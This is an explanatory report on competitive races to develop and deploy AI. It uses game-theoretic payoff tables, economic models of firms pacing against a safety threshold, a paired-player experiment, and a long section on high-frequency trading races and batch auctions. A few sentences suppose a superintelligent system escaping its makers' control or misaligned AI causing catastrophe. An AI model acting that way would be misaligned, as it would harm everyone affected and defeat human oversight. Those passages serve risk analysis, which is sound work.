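# The competitive race to invest in AI among armed forces, companies and financial firms, and whether it can be slowed

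## Why speed in AI is treated as a competitive advantage

An AI race is a contest in which each party develops or deploys AI faster, or spends more on it, because it expects its rivals to do the same. There are three main kinds of competitor. Trading firms compete to react first to a price change. Technology companies compete to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Armed forces compete to put AI to military use before an opponent does. All of them need compute, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines this as the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI developer runs.

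### What each racer hopes to gain

Trading is the simplest case. Suppose an exchange lists a share at $10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth $10.01. The first firm to send a buy order earns the cent, and a firm even a millionth of a second behind earns nothing because the offer is gone. Economists call this a winner-take-all reward, because the first firm gets the whole prize however small its lead. Firms will keep paying to cut their latency (the delay between an event and their system's response) for as long as a rival might do so, although long-term investors gain next to nothing from a price that adjusts a microsecond sooner.

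For technology companies, the benefits of being ahead are less all-or-nothing. A better model attracts customers, whose payments buy more compute. A company also pays to train a model only once, so its training cost per user falls as it gains users. A third benefit, specific to AI, is that a good model can help build the next one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a major AI company, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at such companies. Using AI models to build more capable models, which then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer.

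If that loop is strong, a small lead today could become a large one later. Gan's scenario assumes that, for the same compute, AI research runs ten times as fast at the end of an 18-month period as at the start, so the second half of the gain in capability takes only about three months. These figures are inputs to a model and nobody has measured them, but a company that believes anything close to them will not want to be three months behind.

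Armed forces want to decide and act before an opponent can. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy built on the phrase "speed wins". The strategy treats how fast units adopt AI as decisive, and it calls for software updates that reach the field faster than the enemy can adapt. It also ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend.

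Military races are also driven by the security dilemma. When one state prepares to defend itself, another feels less safe and arms in response, which gives the first more reason to worry. This can happen even if neither state wants a lead. The effect is strongest when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which is especially hard with AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that it is nearly impossible to distinguish military from civilian uses of general-purpose systems, let alone defensive from offensive ones.

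### The race as a two-by-two game

People who call AI a race often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set it out with numbers before arguing against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) Two sides, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters in this first version.

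| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

A race between two hurried developers could end in catastrophe, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Racing remains the dominant strategy, because 1 still beats the 0 that goes to a side left behind. They then also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, on the ground that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This result is weak, because racing still has the higher payoff against a rival that races and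 ties with holding back against a rival that holds back.

The dilemma does disappear if a side that races alone also suffers a loss. Suppose each side that races imposes an expected loss of *c* on both sides, where *c* is the chance of a disaster times the loss it would cause. With the payoffs in the first table and *c* = 1.5, a side that races alone gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, its restrained rival gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and if both race, each gets 2 − 3 = −1.

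| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

A now does best by holding back if its rival holds back (3 against 2.5), and still does best by racing if its rival races (−1 against −1.5). Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It is stable for both sides to hold back or for both to race, but both prefer mutual restraint, and each has reason to race only if it believes the other will.

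When *c* is below 1, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, the best choice depends on what each side expects of the other. A side should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above 2 − *c*, which is 50 percent when *c* is 1.5 and 80 percent when *c* is 1.2. Above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same progression in a richer model of two states deciding whether to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant domains. As the damage from losing control of such a system rises, the best choice shifts from racing, to one that depends on what the other state is expected to do, to a pause by both. If the winner gains a smaller advantage, the shift happens at a lower level of damage. When the states are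 unequal, the model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.

People who disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma mostly disagree about *c*. Katzke and Futerman argue that *c* must be large for superintelligence, because the assumption that makes winning attractive also makes the race dangerous. A system able to overpower a rival superpower's armed forces would give that rival a reason to attack before it was finished, and would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. This is a good argument against someone who believes superintelligence would be a decisive weapon. It applies much less to a trading firm, whose faster connection does not endanger the firm itself, or to a general who expects AI to bring useful but ordinary improvements.

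Each side's choice depends on its beliefs. If A thinks the cost *c* is 0.5, it will race whatever B does. B will foresee this and race too, even if it thinks *c* is 1.5. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, but they concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

The loss *c* also includes an externality, a harm or risk that falls on people other than whoever causes it. If *c* is 0.9, each side races because it counts its own loss of 0.9 and ignores the equal loss to its rival. If it had to count both, a total of 1.8, it would no longer race against a rival that held back. Gan bases his account of AI companies on the same problem, that each company bears only part of the hazard its own speed adds. A catastrophe would also harm people who belong to neither side, and the table leaves them out.

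### "Someone else will get them first"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the classic argument that restraint is futile in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), long before there was a frontier AI industry. He thought humanity could not avoid building machines more intelligent than itself, even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He wrote that the economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance in automation is so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

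The argument is short and sounds like common sense. It needs quite a lot to be true:

1. **Being first brings a large and lasting advantage.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this for AI. A state might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and rivals can close the distance by stealing a model or by training their own on its outputs.
2. **Some rival is able and willing to go ahead.** *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes this for superintelligence, on the ground that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of such a race. There is evidence the other way: Roussel and colleagues cite critics of a moratorium who point to the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.
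3. **The rival's choice does not depend on one's own.** In a trust dilemma it does. A state that races because it is sure the other will may supply the other with its reason.
4. **No rule can bind both sides.** Vinge writes of laws and customs as if each stopped at a border. An agreement that both sides can check would be a different thing, though it may be out of reach.
5. **Whoever gets there first is better off for it.** Vinge's own paper is the best evidence against this. He lists human extinction among the possible results and argues that nobody could reliably confine a superhuman machine. On that view "someone else" wins very little.
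6. **Delay is worth nothing.** A ban that fails after five years has still bought five years. Amodei argues that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them well.

Vinge could reply that he was predicting what people will do, whether or not it is wise, and he did attribute the outcome to humans' "natural competitiveness". But a prediction based on incentives may fail if the incentives change. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this objection to claims of inevitability in general. Karpf argues that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others, and that the present contest between lightly regulated companies results from such choices.

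People still make this argument, including some who want AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, but he also asks for laws that would slow it down. The two positions are compatible if a leader can give up some of its lead and stay ahead. Karpf suggests caution about Amodei as a source because his company was ahead in the commercial race when he proposed to pace it.

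### Four things that "slowing AI" can mean

Proposals to slow AI often talk past each other because the phrase covers at least four different changes.

The simplest form of slowdown is lower spending, with fewer chips ordered and fewer data centres built. It is also the easiest to measure, but it affects capability only indirectly and after a delay, because chips already installed keep running.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean advancing AI capability more slowly, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. Pacing need not involve any cut in spending. In Gan's model, a company paces by giving a smaller share of its compute to research while its total compute keeps growing. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of his 18-month period by only about four months, because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

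Companies can delay releasing a model while continuing their research. In response to Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This protects the public from misuse of the newest model, but it may not ease the race between companies and may even make it worse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms choosing their speed under a shared risk of disaster and find that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment.

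Slower adoption means that a hospital, a bank or an army takes longer to start using an existing model, perhaps because it tests the model first. The US Department of War wants faster adoption and has set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. An army could drop such a target without affecting how fast the models themselves improve.

Anyone judging an attempt to slow a race therefore has to ask what exactly was slowed. Three more questions come out of the payoff tables:

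- **What is the prize for being ahead?** A winner-take-all prize makes the smallest lead worth paying for, while one that rivals can share or copy leaves more room to hold back.
- **Who bears the risk?** A racer that would suffer from its own haste has a reason to slow down by itself. If the harm falls on others, somebody else has to supply the reason.
- **Can rivals see each other's moves?** In a trust dilemma restraint depends on each side's confidence in the other, and inspection can supply it. But an inspector who confirms that a state is keeping its word may also learn which weapons it has, and Katzke and Futerman, drawing on earlier research into arms control, treat this as a main reason why such treaties are rare.

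## When rivals would choose to slow down

In a two-by-two payoff table, each side makes one choice and the game ends. Real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other, and economists have built models that allow some of this. These models show what self-interested rivals would do if their assumptions held, so they are evidence about incentives but only weak evidence about what a particular company or government will do.

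Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The authors were surprised to find that the danger also rises as the teams know more about one another. For example, a team that learns it is slightly behind can close the gap by cutting corners. But each team in this model sets its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond to a rival's choice. Later models drop that restriction, and in them information often reduces the danger.

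### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The model also has a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that handle AI. This threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot change.

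As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens if one hasn't happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, two firms that advance side by side both earn more.

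In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold, and discount future profits at rate *r*.

- **Both race forever.** Profits grow at rate α − β, but the firms must survive the hazard to collect them. Racing is worth 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) times current annual profit.
- **Both pace.** The firms advance at speed *g*, in step with safety, and face no hazard. Profits grow more slowly, so pacing is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

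Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). With α − β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, that cutoff is 0.10, or roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster per year.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 6.67 |

At a hazard of 0.05, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing, because either can secure a payoff of at least 10 by racing, whatever the other does. They can sustain it at 0.15, because if one firm speeds up, the other falls behind and starts racing too, which leaves the first firm with a payoff of 5 instead of 6.67.

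Even then, the firms may not pace, because racing may still be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Racing stops being an equilibrium only above a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.20 if α is 0.4 and β is 0.2. In this example, below 0.10, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. From 0.10 to 0.20, both are equilibria, so the firms could end up doing either. Above 0.20, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

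There are two cutoffs because a leader loses less profit when its rival slows too than when it slows alone. A leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up 1 − *g* of progress per year. If its rival keeps racing, the leader loses profit at rate (1 − *g*)α. If its rival also slows, the leader gets (1 − *g*)β back, because its competitor is weaker than it would otherwise be. The region between the cutoffs, where the firms face a trust dilemma, is wide when each firm's progress badly hurts the other.

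In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows while its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout, and even that small loss is enough for a profit-maximizing firm to refuse to slow down.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, since firms give up less speed to keep pace with it. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.10 to 0.04 and the other from 0.20 to 0.08. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

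Restraint is also easier to start early. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. If the frontier is already too far beyond the threshold, the leader prefers to race forever, because it would give up growth during a long wait and still be exposed to disaster.

These results depend on the strong assumption that both firms know where the threshold is and agree on the hazard above it. Here too, one optimist is enough to set off a race. Ten percent a year is also a very high hazard for two firms to require before they slow down. It is this high partly because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they counted some of the loss to society.

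### What rivals can see of each other

Firms keep to a slower pace because they expect a rival to notice cheating and respond. AI companies develop models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm builds a model and when its rival sees it. A firm that secretly goes to full speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. Its rival then starts racing, but too late to take that lead away.

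In the middle region, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, their formula gives a longest workable lag of about eight months when the hazard is 0.11 and about four years when it is 0.15, so firms that barely prefer pacing need to see each other's work quickly. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff it holds however long the lag is.

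This gives firms a selfish reason to let outsiders inspect their work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's and could report on AI models long before their release. If anything, the economic model understates the case for such evaluators, because it assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. A real company can use an unreleased AI model to help build the next one, and the unreleased model could do damage before the public sees it.

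However, more visibility does not always help. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why such a deal is hard. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk of one more step outweighs the private gain from it. A firm at that point can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and want to stop too.

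When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, whichever stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. If they learn sooner, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

Between very distrustful rivals, an inspection system that is somewhat better than nothing could do more harm than good. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, suppose each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. The firms can still agree to stop at the same moment if news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between 0.6 and 2.3, that agreement fails because each firm loses little by waiting for proof. If the delay is shorter still, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a reasonable rival will follow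 almost at once. The exact numbers mean little, but anyone who designs inspections for an AI agreement should worry about the effect.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, which Tan first circulated in December 2025, the prospect of a bigger shared catastrophe does not deter the racers.

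In one model, two states are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs *I*. The system is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth *V* to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the other. Otherwise, it causes a disaster in which each state loses *D*.

- The leader expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- The follower expects −(1 − π)*D*.

Subtract one from the other and *D* disappears. Leading beats following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the disaster would be.

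If *I* = 8, π = 0.8 and *D* = 100, leading beats following once *V* passes 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* passes 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region", where a state deploys although it expects to lose by it. At *V* = 20, for example, the leader's expected payoff is −12 and the follower's is −20. If *D* doubles to 200, the region extends from 10 to 60.

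The algebra is right, but the result depends almost entirely on what the leader compares deploying with. A state that expects −12 from deploying does so because the alternative is −20. Both states would get 0 if neither deployed, but Tan rules this out by assuming that the race is already under way and that if one side waits, its rival will deploy. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons. A state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so waiting is worth 0 and *D* stays in the comparison. With the same numbers, a first strike would need a prize of 35 to be worthwhile.

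| | Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| **What each side chooses** | A speed, which it can change at any time | When to deploy, once and irreversibly |
| **If one side holds back** | The other may see this and hold back too | The other deploys anyway |
| **If both hold back** | No risk at or below the safety threshold | Outside the model |
| **The prize** | Growing profits for both, more for the leader | Nearly everything goes to the first |

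The two models overlap more than their conclusions suggest. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a firm also does best to race if its rival will race no matter what. The models differ when the hazard is very high. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can then reduce the danger by pausing, because the hazard depends on how far the leader itself has gone. In Tan's model, pausing doesn't reduce the danger because the rival takes over the work.

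Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions look closer to the situation of today's AI companies, which release one model after another and share a market. Tan's assumptions would fit two states in a final race for a system that each believes will decide their rivalry. Whether such a race will ever happen is disputed.

Tan's model does capture a motive missing from the others. A state may race because it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. If the loss from a disaster, *D*, is 100, the state would rather pay 8 to deploy a *worthless* system first (an expected payoff of −28) than let the rival go ahead (−30). With this motive, a larger potential disaster speeds up the race, and the racers who worry most have the most reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several heads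 of AI companies, including Amodei.

Since the size of the disaster does not deter anyone, Tan looks for ways to change the other payoffs. One is to make the leader put up collateral before deployment and forfeit it if no independent body has certified the system as safe. To match what is best for both sides together, the collateral would have to be 2*D*, an amount Tan admits nobody could post for a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize. In the example with *D* = 100, the loser would need a guaranteed 42 percent of it. Such a split is hard to imagine between rival states that see AI as a route to dominance, though less so between companies.

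### Gan's estimate of how much a common rule would slow the race

Regulators can't tell from any of this how long a slowdown might last. Gan tries to estimate it for three AI companies. His scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company commits a fixed share of its compute to capability research. Reaching the end point early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any company wipes out what all three have at stake.

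| | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two companies race** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three companies race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five race** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan leads with a comparison of 18 months against 69. The 18 months is an input, which Gan took, along with the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the commercial contest so that three racing companies would choose to spend half their compute on research. The 69 months is the model's result under these assumptions.

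The common rule would also nearly halt research, cutting its share of compute from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. The period ends after 69 months only because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months despite the cut, growing nearly 3,000-fold by then. If investors lost interest in companies that had almost stopped improving their models, compute would grow more slowly and the period would last much longer. A government might more plausibly adopt the rule with a 12-month cap on delay, which still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

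If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 12 percent, the set-up no longer works, because no strength of contest makes three companies choose to spend half their compute on research. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, which is below that threshold, but he argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

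Four of his results bear on how a slowdown might work.

**One company's restraint achieves little.** If one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the common rule would bring.

**Adding companies can speed up the race**, because each company has one more rival to take the prize from and counts a smaller part of the total hazard as its own. The result depends on how the hazard adds up. If every extra company adds a fixed amount of hazard, each company may do less research as the field grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

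**Complete openness would slow everyone down.** If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and all would fully share the danger from any research. Gan says that real open-source releases are less open than this, since companies publish late and keep some research private. His model also counts only the danger of misaligned AI, not the danger that people might misuse freely published systems.

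**Audits without a speed limit do not slow the race.** Gan applies this argument to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord lets each company choose its speed, so each gains as much as before from going faster. This result follows almost directly from how he built the model. Audits could still reduce the risk. In the model, if they pushed every company to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies would respond by raising research from 50 to 75 percent.

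That last response shows a weakness in the model. A company that devotes 25 percent of its compute to safety and 75 percent to research has none left for its customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' goals, so the companies in his model can give up their whole business to go faster. Real companies need revenue and probably could not race this hard.

### An experiment with paired players

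In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each player acting as a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the other player chose. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

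Moving faster carried the risk of a setback. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. One who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

By a rough calculation, the players face a trust dilemma too. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, where each player sticks to one choice throughout, each gets 59 points if both play Safe and can expect about 27 if both play Unsafe. If only one plays Unsafe, that player can expect about 49 and the Safe rival gets 5. Each player therefore does better by matching the rival's choice.

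Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People played Unsafe almost equally often at 60 and 90 percent. The researchers later added a 10 percent group, which behaved differently, but they describe the direction inconsistently. According to a figure caption, this group played Unsafe less often, while the signs of the test statistics and regressions indicate that it did so more often.

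They then explored what else might explain the choices. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. If the other player had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it roughly doubled. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

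That last finding, which gave the paper its title, has the weakest support. In the regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and the effect is barely significant (p = 0.048). It loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. The effect of the rival's last move is better supported, but it was less than half as large, and just short of significant, in a second analysis that gave each pair its own baseline.

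The game's rules offer a simpler explanation for why people who are behind take risks. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Are More Diverse* that only a player who wins or ties can suffer the setback. A player who expects to lose can therefore choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment each round without expecting to face that risk. Fear of falling behind may play a part, but players who simply calculated their payoffs would behave the same way. When Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the same game, they found that a model could reproduce the rules accurately and still fail to keep track of the race or calculate its expected payoff. Human players had to pass a comprehension test, but some of them may also have played without a clear idea of the odds.

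The experiment's useful finding for companies and states is that players copied each other. This fits the idea that one developer's haste can spread to another that has no special taste for risk, and that visible restraint might spread too. The experiment does not show that competition causes recklessness, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. It also does not test the central danger in the models by Fudenberg and Koh, by Tan and by Gan, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players could also see each other's progress, past choices and accumulated risk. AI companies and armies know much less about their rivals, and the people who decide for them answer to boards, investors, voters or commanders.

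## Trading firms, from microseconds to AI computing

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares, futures and other assets within tiny fractions of a second. Their race for speed is a useful first case because economists have measured it closely and exchanges have tried several ways to slow it.

### How a stale price starts a race

Suppose the same share trades on two exchanges, A and B. On B, a market maker (a firm that makes money by continually offering both to buy and to sell) has offered to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01. News arrives, and buyers on A are now willing to pay £10.05. The offer on B has become a stale quote, 4 pence too low, and anyone who buys the shares on B and sells them on A makes £40. The market maker sends B a message to cancel the offer while its rivals send messages to accept it. Traders call accepting a stale quote before it is cancelled sniping,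 and economists call it latency arbitrage.

All these firms have seen the same public price, so none has inside knowledge. Being as fast as everyone else doesn't protect the market maker, because the exchange handles messages one at a time and only one can be first. Budish (2023) explains in *Viewpoint* that if *N* equally fast firms take part, including the market maker, the market maker loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. With six firms, it loses five times out of six, for an average loss of about £33.

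Investors end up paying for this through the spread, the gap between the prices at which a market maker buys and sells. In Budish's model, nobody has private information and holding shares costs nothing, so competition ought to push the spread to zero. Sniping prevents that. A firm will only post quotes if it earns as much from quoting as it could from sniping other firms' quotes, and this gives a simple condition:

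*investor trades per hour × half the spread = price jumps per hour × average profit from sniping a jump*

Say investors make 30 one-share trades an hour, and the price jumps 10 times an hour by 4 pence. The condition holds when half the spread is 1 penny. Investors then pay 30 pence an hour, and snipers can make 3 pence on each of the 10 jumps, which is also 30 pence. New firms enter the race until total spending on speed equipment reaches 30 pence an hour. The prize, the spending on speed and the cost to investors are therefore the same 30 pence. For the firms, the race is close to a pure prisoner's dilemma.

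*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race for speed to the design of the market. Most exchanges trade continuously, treating time as infinitely divisible and processing orders one by one, so a firm can take the whole prize with a lead of just a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable was soon obsolete, and firms have since paid for microwave links, trading programs built into chips, and space on the roofs of exchanges. According to Budish, this investment has not competed the profits away.

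### Counting races by their losers

A race occurs when several firms go for the same quote at almost the same moment and some fail. Ordinary market data record the winning trade but not the failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found those attempts in the exchange's message records, which include failed messages such as an order to buy at a quote that had already gone or a request to cancel that came too late.

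Two of the paper's three authors worked at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and they obtained the messages through a legal power to demand them. The data cover nine weeks of trading on the London Stock Exchange in late 2015. Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the UK's 100 largest listed companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, and small random delays inside the exchange's computers decided the result.

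The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly one in five lost money, judged by the share price a second later. But races made up about 22 percent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for 82 percent of the wins and 87 percent of the losses. These firms did about 80 percent of the buying and selling against other people's quotes in races but supplied only 42 percent of those quotes, so on balance they took money from everyone else.

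Aquilina and colleagues express the cost of these races as a tax on trading. Profits from races equal 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races. On a £10,000 trade that is 53 pence, out of a total spread cost of a little over £3. A pension fund that trades £100 million of shares would pay about £5,300. Spread over all trading, including the races, the figure is 0.42 basis points, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. The researchers estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent.

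They put the worldwide total at about $5 billion a year for shares alone. This estimate is much rougher than the others because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange to the rest of the world. It also depends on what counts as a race. With the widest definition they tried, which allows up to 3 milliseconds between messages, races make up 44 percent of FTSE 100 volume instead of 22 percent.

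The sums help explain why the race has lasted. Very few investors would notice 53 pence, let alone campaign over it, while the half-dozen firms that dominate the races have a great deal to lose.

### Do fast traders help investors?

The usual defence of high-frequency trading is that fast firms are also market makers. A firm that can cancel a stale quote quickly takes less risk with each quote it posts, so it can quote a narrower spread. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) reviews the research and finds support for this. Fast firms typically narrow spreads when they act as market makers, though they raise costs for whoever posted the quote when they snipe. Researchers have not agreed on whether fast trading makes prices more informative overall.

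Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading made trading cheaper. But most of the improvement seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms still measured the speed race in milliseconds at best. We therefore can't infer much about the value of saving another 5 microseconds from the benefits of replacing human traders with computers.

Rain provides a better test because it disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, which only a small number of traders can use. Shkilko and Sokolov found that spreads narrowed when this happened, according to Aramian and Comerton-Forde. If the fastest links were good for investors, spreads should have widened. Breckenfelder similarly found that competition between high-frequency traders widened the average spread by 5 percent in Swedish trading in 2009 and 2010.

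So the defence is quite convincing for automated market making but weak for competing over the last few microseconds. But the six firms that dominated the London races also supplied many of the quotes, so a rule that drove them out of the market altogether might leave investors worse off.

### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose an exchange that would remove the reward for being fastest. It would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price.

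In the example above, the market maker now has until the end of the interval to cancel its £10.01 offer. If it fails to, several rivals will want the shares in the same auction, where being first no longer helps. They have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up towards £10.05, so they gain little or nothing at the market maker's expense.

Speed still has a small value, because news might arrive just before the interval closes. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rival can act on news the rival will miss, but only if the news arrives during a particular 100 microseconds, which is one-thousandth of the tenth-of-a-second interval. Even then, it has to bid against any other firm that is equally fast.

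In laboratory markets, Aldrich and López Vargas found that such auctions improved trading conditions compared with continuous trading. The history of real exchanges is less encouraging. Taiwan's stock exchange, a large market, ran batch auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The switch is evidence of what an exchange may prefer, but much weaker evidence of what is good for investors. Any before-and-after comparison has to separate the effects of the new rules from those of the panic selling at the start of the pandemic. Taiwan's interval was also fifty times as long as a tenth of a second, and a trader might reasonably object to waiting five seconds but not a tenth of a second.

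### Speed bumps

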